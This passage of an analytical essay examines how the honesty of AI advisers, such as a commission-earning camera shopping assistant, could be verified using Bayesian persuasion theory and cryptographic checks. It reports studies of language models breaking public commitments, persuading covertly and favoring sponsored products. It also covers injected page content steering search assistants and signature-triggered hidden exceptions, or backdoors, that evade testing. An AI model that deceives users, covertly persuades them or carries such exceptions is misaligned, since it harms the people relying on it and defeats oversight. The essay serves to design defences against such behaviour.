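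The researchers measured how informative the senders' messages were by calculating the correlation between the ball's color and the guess a perfect Bayesian would make from the messages. The correlation is 0 if the messages are useless and 1 if they reveal the color. The researchers used the last ten rounds, when the players had some experience.

| Chance that the rule binds | Lying allowed: predicted | Lying allowed: observed | No lying: predicted | No lying: observed |
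|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Commitment power changed behavior as predicted. Senders who could lie gave more information when the rule was more likely to bind, while senders who couldn't lie gave less, because they could commit to hiding good news. In the 80% sessions with lying, senders on average announced fairly informative rules (a correlation of 0.43) and secretly replaced them with nearly useless ones (0.02).

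Receivers seem to have expected this. In the 20% sessions, their guesses hardly depended on what the announced rule implied, while in the 100% sessions they guessed red more often the stronger the evidence for it. But when lying was allowed and the rule was fully binding, the correlation between their guesses and the color was only 0.22, while perfect Bayesians would have reached 0.34 with the same messages. Many receivers did not guess red when the odds were exactly even, so a sender would have earned the most by giving more information than the theory recommends, enough for a correlation of about 0.60. The prosecutor faces the same risk if he relies on the judge to convict when the probability of guilt is exactly 0.5.

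The senders' biggest mistake was ignoring their power to commit. In the 80% sessions with lying, about 46% of strategies resembled the theoretical optimum, but in another 30% the sender announced "red" for both colors and kept to it after seeing the ball. Fréchette and colleagues call this commitment blindness, since these senders acted as if nothing bound them. They can't tell whether the players misunderstood the rules or misjudged the receivers.

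A ban on lying more than doubled the information senders gave, from 0.34 to 0.77, although theory predicts that it makes no difference once the rule always binds. This gives the designer of an AI adviser some reason to prefer a check on false statements to a check on random ones, where both are possible.

### Language models in the same roles

Researchers have started to put language models in these games, though mostly without a stage that commits the sender to a rule. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) casts one model as a prosecutor who should "strategically reveal the evidence" to get a conviction, and tells another, the judge, to update by Bayes's rule. The prosecutor chooses what to present and how to frame it in each round, and nothing in the prompts requires it to follow a rule announced beforehand.

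*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models disclose information in ways closer to what Bayesian persuasion predicts. It measures disclosure by how much the wording of messages varies between contexts, a rough guide that can't show whether a model sends each message as often as it promised. The paper also acknowledges that models acting as receivers are imperfect Bayesians. Lin and colleagues used models to work out the best strategies, not to play them. Of the models they tried on problems with known answers, only OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were reliable enough to use. GPT-4o's failure to draw with 70/30 odds showed that following a rule is a different skill from finding the best one.

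Models do break promises when nothing enforces them. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) states in its full title that frontier models "easily break public promises for self-interest". *When Agents Lie* (2026) tracks how often models broke their stated commitments over ten rounds of several games. In a public goods game, where players decide how much to pay into a shared pot, the GPT model broke 97% of its commitments in the first round and 5% in the last. The Claude model's rate fell from 100% to 8%. In a game where someone has to volunteer for a task that lowers their own payoff, the GPT model's rate rose from 10% to 33%.

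Such drift makes it harder to check frequencies by counting reports. The GPT model averaged 25.5% in the public goods game, but hardly any of the ten rounds were near that average. The calculation behind the 820 reports assumes a constant rate, so a receiver would have to test early and late reports separately and collect enough of each.

No published experiment seems to have varied the probability that a language model's announced rule binds, as the urn experiment did with students. A tester who writes the case files knows which defendants are guilty, so such an experiment would need only about 430 files on innocent defendants to tell a rate of 3/7 from one of 1/2. That knowledge would also let the tester see whether the system had moved messages between cases. The result would apply to real cases only if the system couldn't tell them from the test files.

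## What no check on the draw can show

Suppose a shopper asks an AI assistant about a camera and it answers "buy". The operator earns a commission on each sale and has announced a version of the prosecutor's rule: the assistant says "buy" for every camera that suits the shopper and for 3/7 of those that don't. Of 100 cameras, 30 suit her. She buys a camera if it is at least as likely to suit her as not, so an operator who follows the rule sells 60. The answer came with a zero-knowledge proof, a beacon supplied part of the seed, and the operator never saw the answer. She has checked all of this, but she can still end up with a camera that doesn't suit her more often than the rule implies.

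### Whether the finding is true

As in the courtroom example, a false finding still produces a valid proof. If an operator seals "suitable" for 7 of the 70 unsuitable cameras, the operator sells 64 cameras, of which only 30 (47%) suit the shopper, and she would stop buying if she knew this.

Honest mistakes do the same damage. If the model classifies 95% of both kinds of camera correctly, a "buy" is right only 48% of the time. The operator can compensate by having the model say "buy" for 38%, instead of 43%, of the cameras it classifies as unsuitable, which loses fewer than two sales in 100. But the operator has to know the model's error rate, and the shopper has to believe that figure.

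For bank stress tests, Azar leaves it to auditors to verify the finding, and they have standard ways to check whether a bank holds the assets it claims. There is no established way to verify that a camera suits a particular person.

Research on verifiable privacy has run into the same problem. Bontekoe and colleagues describe an earlier system that checks only whether each input lies in the allowed range. *VDDP* (2025), a protocol for many clients and several servers, verifies that the clients' databases are valid. Neither check would help the shopper much, because "suitable" and "unsuitable" are both allowed values.

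Bontekoe and colleagues' signed smart-meter readings offer more protection, and other trusted components, such as the secure chip in a phone, could sign data the same way. The signature also covers the time, so a dishonest app can't pass off an old reading as new. The receiver needs a list of genuine components' keys. Anyone who breaks into a component can sign whatever they like, and Bontekoe and colleagues see no clear way to avoid assuming that the components are secure.

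A shop could copy the idea by having a test laboratory sign each camera's battery life and a warehouse sign its return rate. A fixed formula would turn these figures and the shopper's stated needs into a finding, and one proof could cover every step from the signed figures to the reported word. The shopper would then have to trust the laboratory instead of the operator. This works only for qualities that somebody can measure.

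A language model that reads product pages relies on text that sellers wrote. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites work in which crafted page content made commercial search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit competing products. A signature on such a page would prove who wrote it but wouldn't prove that it was true.

For judgments that no instrument can make, the best remedy is an auditor who re-tests a random sample of cameras. The auditor should sample from the "suitable" findings, because those are the ones the operator gains from falsifying. Suppose the operator falsifies the findings for 2% of unsuitable cameras, which is enough to push the shopper's belief below one half. An auditor who re-tests 50 "suitable" cameras from a large catalogue has a 90% chance of catching at least one false finding, compared with 51% when sampling from all cameras. If the model also makes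 honest mistakes, one wrong finding doesn't prove falsification, so the auditor has to compare error rates, which takes many more tests.

### What the surrounding text adds

The rule governs one word, but an assistant usually writes a paragraph around it. A model that knows the finding may sound less sure about a camera that doesn't suit the shopper. Suppose it calls 60% of the unsuitable cameras it recommends "decent", but only 20% of the suitable ones. Of the 60 cameras with a "buy", it calls 24 "decent", and only 6 of those suit her. A shopper who notices the pattern skips those 24 and buys the other 36, so the operator loses 24 sales even though every draw was honest.

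In *Information Design with Large Language Models*, Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025) use "framing" only for wording that the sender chooses before learning the state. They point out that wording that varies with the state is another signal. An announced rule would therefore have to give the probability of every possible paragraph in each state, and no operator could write that out in a form a shopper could use.

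Wording that is the same for every camera can still change what the shopper believes before she reads the recommendation. Dütting and colleagues adapt the prosecutor example to show how small a change in belief can alter the decision. (Their text swaps guilt and innocence, but the numbers work once the two are swapped back.) The defendant is guilty with probability 33%, and the prosecutor's fixed rule is to report "guilty" for every guilty defendant and half of the innocent ones. The judge acquits everyone. If the prosecutor's wording raises her initial belief in guilt from 33% to one third, she convicts about 66% of defendants.

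The camera seller can combine framing with a new rule. If a cheerful introduction convinces the shopper that 35% of cameras suit her, the operator can announce a rate of 7/13 for unsuitable cameras instead of 3/7. The draws all still pass inspection, but the seller sells 68 cameras instead of 60, and only 44% of them suit her.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how much wording matters. In the study, 2,012 people chose an e-book from a large catalogue, using either a search page or one of five AI models. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored". The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were in fact sponsored, or zero if the participant noticed no bias.

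| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, placed near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placed first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The choice of sponsored books was random, so a check on the draw would have found nothing wrong. The rise from 26.8% to 61.2% came from what the model wrote. The people it persuaded were about as likely as the others to keep their book rather than take a dollar, so they don't seem to have valued their books less. After the researchers explained the experiment, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups.

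The safest remedy is a fixed template, with one text for "buy" and another for "don't buy", in which only the camera's name and price change. People tend to find such texts less useful. *On Explaining Recommendations with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes a study in which 97 participants preferred a language model's explanations to simpler ones, partly for the background information they gave. *User Preferences for Large Language Model versus Template-Based Explanations of Movie Recommendations* (Albert, Balfroid and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar preference among 25 AI researchers, though their opinions varied too much for firm conclusions.

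*Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 759 people saw film recommendations with no explanation, a generic one, or one that referred to films they had already seen. The tailored texts met people's needs better than the generic ones and made them keener to watch the film. But one of the measured benefits was agreement with the statement "The text makes me want to watch this movie." Some of the benefit lost by using a template is therefore persuasion, which a shopper may be glad to do without.

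A second model could write a tailored text without access to the finding. It would get only the drawn word, the shopper's stated needs and facts she can already see, so its wording couldn't reveal more about the finding than the drawn word does. It might recognize the camera, though, and add details it wasn't given. Albert and colleagues noticed that models added unverified details about films, and suggest replacing titles with numbered labels to prevent this. The second model could also describe every camera too favorably, so the operator would need to fix its instructions in advance and let an auditor read them.

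Shoppers can also impose a format. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as assistants on a flight-booking site that favored sponsored airlines, whose tickets cost about twice as much. Ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table and then the cheapest acceptable flight, the rate fell to 1.0%. Most of the effect probably came from asking for the cheapest flight, because doing so without a table cut the rate to 2.4%. The method works only if the user knows to ask, and it suits flights better than cameras, where the cheapest is often not the best choice.

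### Which reports the promise covers

An operator can follow the rule for every camera the assistant discusses and still choose which cameras it discusses. Suppose the assistant discusses only the 40 cameras with the highest commissions, of which 6 suit the shopper. Under the rule, it says "buy" for those 6 and about 15 others, so a "buy" is right only 29% of the time. The operator has to announce how it selects cameras, and the shopper's starting belief has to be about the selected cameras.

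Checks on the draw also can't reveal unlogged runs. A beacon stops the operator from choosing the seed, but the operator can still try different versions of the case file before submitting one. If the model wrongly rates an unsuitable camera as suitable 5% of the time, and its errors on different versions are independent, trying five versions will produce at least one false "suitable" for 23% of unsuitable cameras. The operator can then submit the version that produced it, and a replay will confirm the finding. An independent party should supply the file, or at least fix its format so tightly that only one version is possible.

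The company may also have systems that the promise doesn't cover. If it offers an extended warranty only on cameras that the assistant found suitable, the shopper can infer the finding from the warranty and buy just the 30 good ones. A newsletter might also promote a camera after the assistant has told her "don't buy". The promise should therefore cover every part of the company that uses the findings, as well as every conversation about the same camera. Auditors can look for undeclared systems, but nobody can prove that a company has none.

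Shoppers can compare answers too. If two people with the same needs get separate draws, a "don't buy" to either shows both that the camera is unsuitable. The operator can prevent this by using one draw for everyone with the same needs, but then it can't tailor its recommendations to how cautious each person is.

Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang (2025), in *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion*, work out how much a sender gains by tailoring messages to each receiver when those messages may leak. In their example, a seller recommends a product to three buyers in private. The first follows a recommendation even if the seller recommends bad products as often as good ones. The second follows it only if the seller recommends bad products at most half as often, and the third only if at most a thousandth as often. The seller does best by recommending every good product to all three buyers, and recommending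 a bad product always to the first, half the time to the second and once in 1,000 times to the third. If each sale brings in 1, the seller makes about 0.9 on average on a bad product after production costs.

If the third buyer tells the others he got no recommendation, they know the product is bad, because he would have got one if it were good. The seller's payoff on bad products drops from 0.9 to 0.002.

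A more robust rule flips a separate coin for each buyer when the product is good, so a missing recommendation no longer proves the product is bad. When the product is bad, the rule recommends it to the same groups of buyers as before but a quarter as often. The seller then makes about 0.22 on a bad product, even if any one buyer shares a message. But each buyer misses half of the recommendations for good products.

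The seller can lose more when more messages leak. Suppose each buyer may see k messages meant for others. If each additional sale is worth more to the seller than the last, as in the example, keeping the rule convincing despite the leaks can reduce the seller's payoff by a factor that grows like 2^k, up to the number of buyers. With 1,000 buyers, about ten leaks per buyer can then make private messages no better than a public one. If each additional sale is worth less than the last, the factor grows only in proportion to k. A seller can plan for a known number of leaks, but one popular post could show a message to every customer.

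### Whether the rule has a hidden exception

A tester could submit hundreds of cameras of known quality and compare the answers with the announced rule. In their paper on verifying private training, Bell and colleagues prove that such black-box testing can't rule out a deliberate exception.

They consider a company that trains models on customers' data and promises differential privacy. Its software checks an agreed place in the data for a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the software runs a different training method, which can leak the data. Otherwise it trains as the company promised. Only someone with the secret signing key can produce a valid signature, so a tester without the key never sees the exception. The theorem covers any private training algorithm, provided that unforgeable signatures exist. The same trick works after training, with a model that reveals its training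 data when given a signed question.

A shopping assistant could have the same kind of exception. The operator could sell signatures to camera makers, who would hide them in a product photo or in invisible characters on the page. The assistant would say that any camera with a valid signature was suitable and assess the others honestly. A tester who made up product pages would never trigger the exception.

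The result applies less fully to a recorded case, because the signature is then in the file, and an auditor who notices the false finding can resubmit the file with parts removed. The operator can make this harder by having signatures expire. If the reporting rule is a small published table that turns a finding and a seed into a word, the exception can't be hidden there, so it has to be in the model that reads the page or in the software around it. A proof that the announced model produced the finding would rule out extra software, but not an exception that the operator had trained into the model.

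Bell and colleagues propose verifying the training itself through an exchange between the company and a checker. For a simple classifier trained on data the size of a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, this took about three hours on a laptop, compared with roughly 100 hours for an earlier method. The method works for convex problems, in which training can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best, so it doesn't apply to language models. It also proves privacy, which has a precise mathematical definition, and nobody has a similar definition of reading a product page honestly.

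Even without a hidden exception, a description in words may leave out details that matter. When Maier and colleagues rebuilt an earlier experiment from its published description, a length limit on the model that graded the answers made the measured rate of sponsored recommendations 4.7% instead of about 65%. An operator should therefore publish the code and settings as well as the rule.

A rule can also be public and complete but still bad for the people who rely on it. *Against All Odds* examined 20,000 rounds of a casino game that lets players verify each draw. The results closely matched the advertised odds, under which players lose an average of 3% of what they bet. The camera rule is similar, since the shopper, like the judge, gains nothing by following it.

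### Who runs the checks

Few shoppers will verify a proof themselves. The best evidence comes from elections, where researchers have long built systems that let voters check their own votes. *An Internet Voting System Fatally Flawed in Creative New Ways* (2024) cites a test in which voters got a printed ballot with one choice deliberately changed, and only 7% reported it. The paper argues that even fewer would check a digital signature and look it up on a public list days later.

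Some systems let a voter challenge an encrypted ballot before casting it. The machine then has to reveal how it encrypted the vote, and the voter starts again with a new ballot. According to *A Protocol for Cast-as-Intended Verifiability with a Second Device* (2023), usability studies found that voters tend not to challenge ballots and have serious trouble understanding the process. *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* (2026) warns that a check the average voter can't understand might even reduce trust in the result.

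A few careful people can protect everyone else if the operator can't tell who they are. If 7% of shoppers check and the operator sends 50 false reports at random, the chance that nobody notices is under 3%. If only one shopper in 1,000 checks, it is 95%. An operator whose app records who opens the verification page can limit its false reports to people who never open it. The voting challenge prevents this targeting because the machine has to encrypt the vote before it knows whether the voter will check. A shopping assistant can't copy the challenge directly, because each restart would give the shopper another draw.

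Delegation looks more promising. *Cryptographic Verifiability for Voter Registration Systems* (2025) describes a system in which advocacy groups and other members of the public can continuously check the records. A consumer group could do the same for shopping assistants. Zero-knowledge proofs would let the group check every report without learning the findings or the seeds. If several groups check the same list, a single honest group can report a failed proof, and anyone with the right software can confirm that it fails.

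The shopper still has to know that the word on her screen is the one the consumer group checked. An app from the group could compare the two words for her, if she installs it and trusts the people who wrote it.
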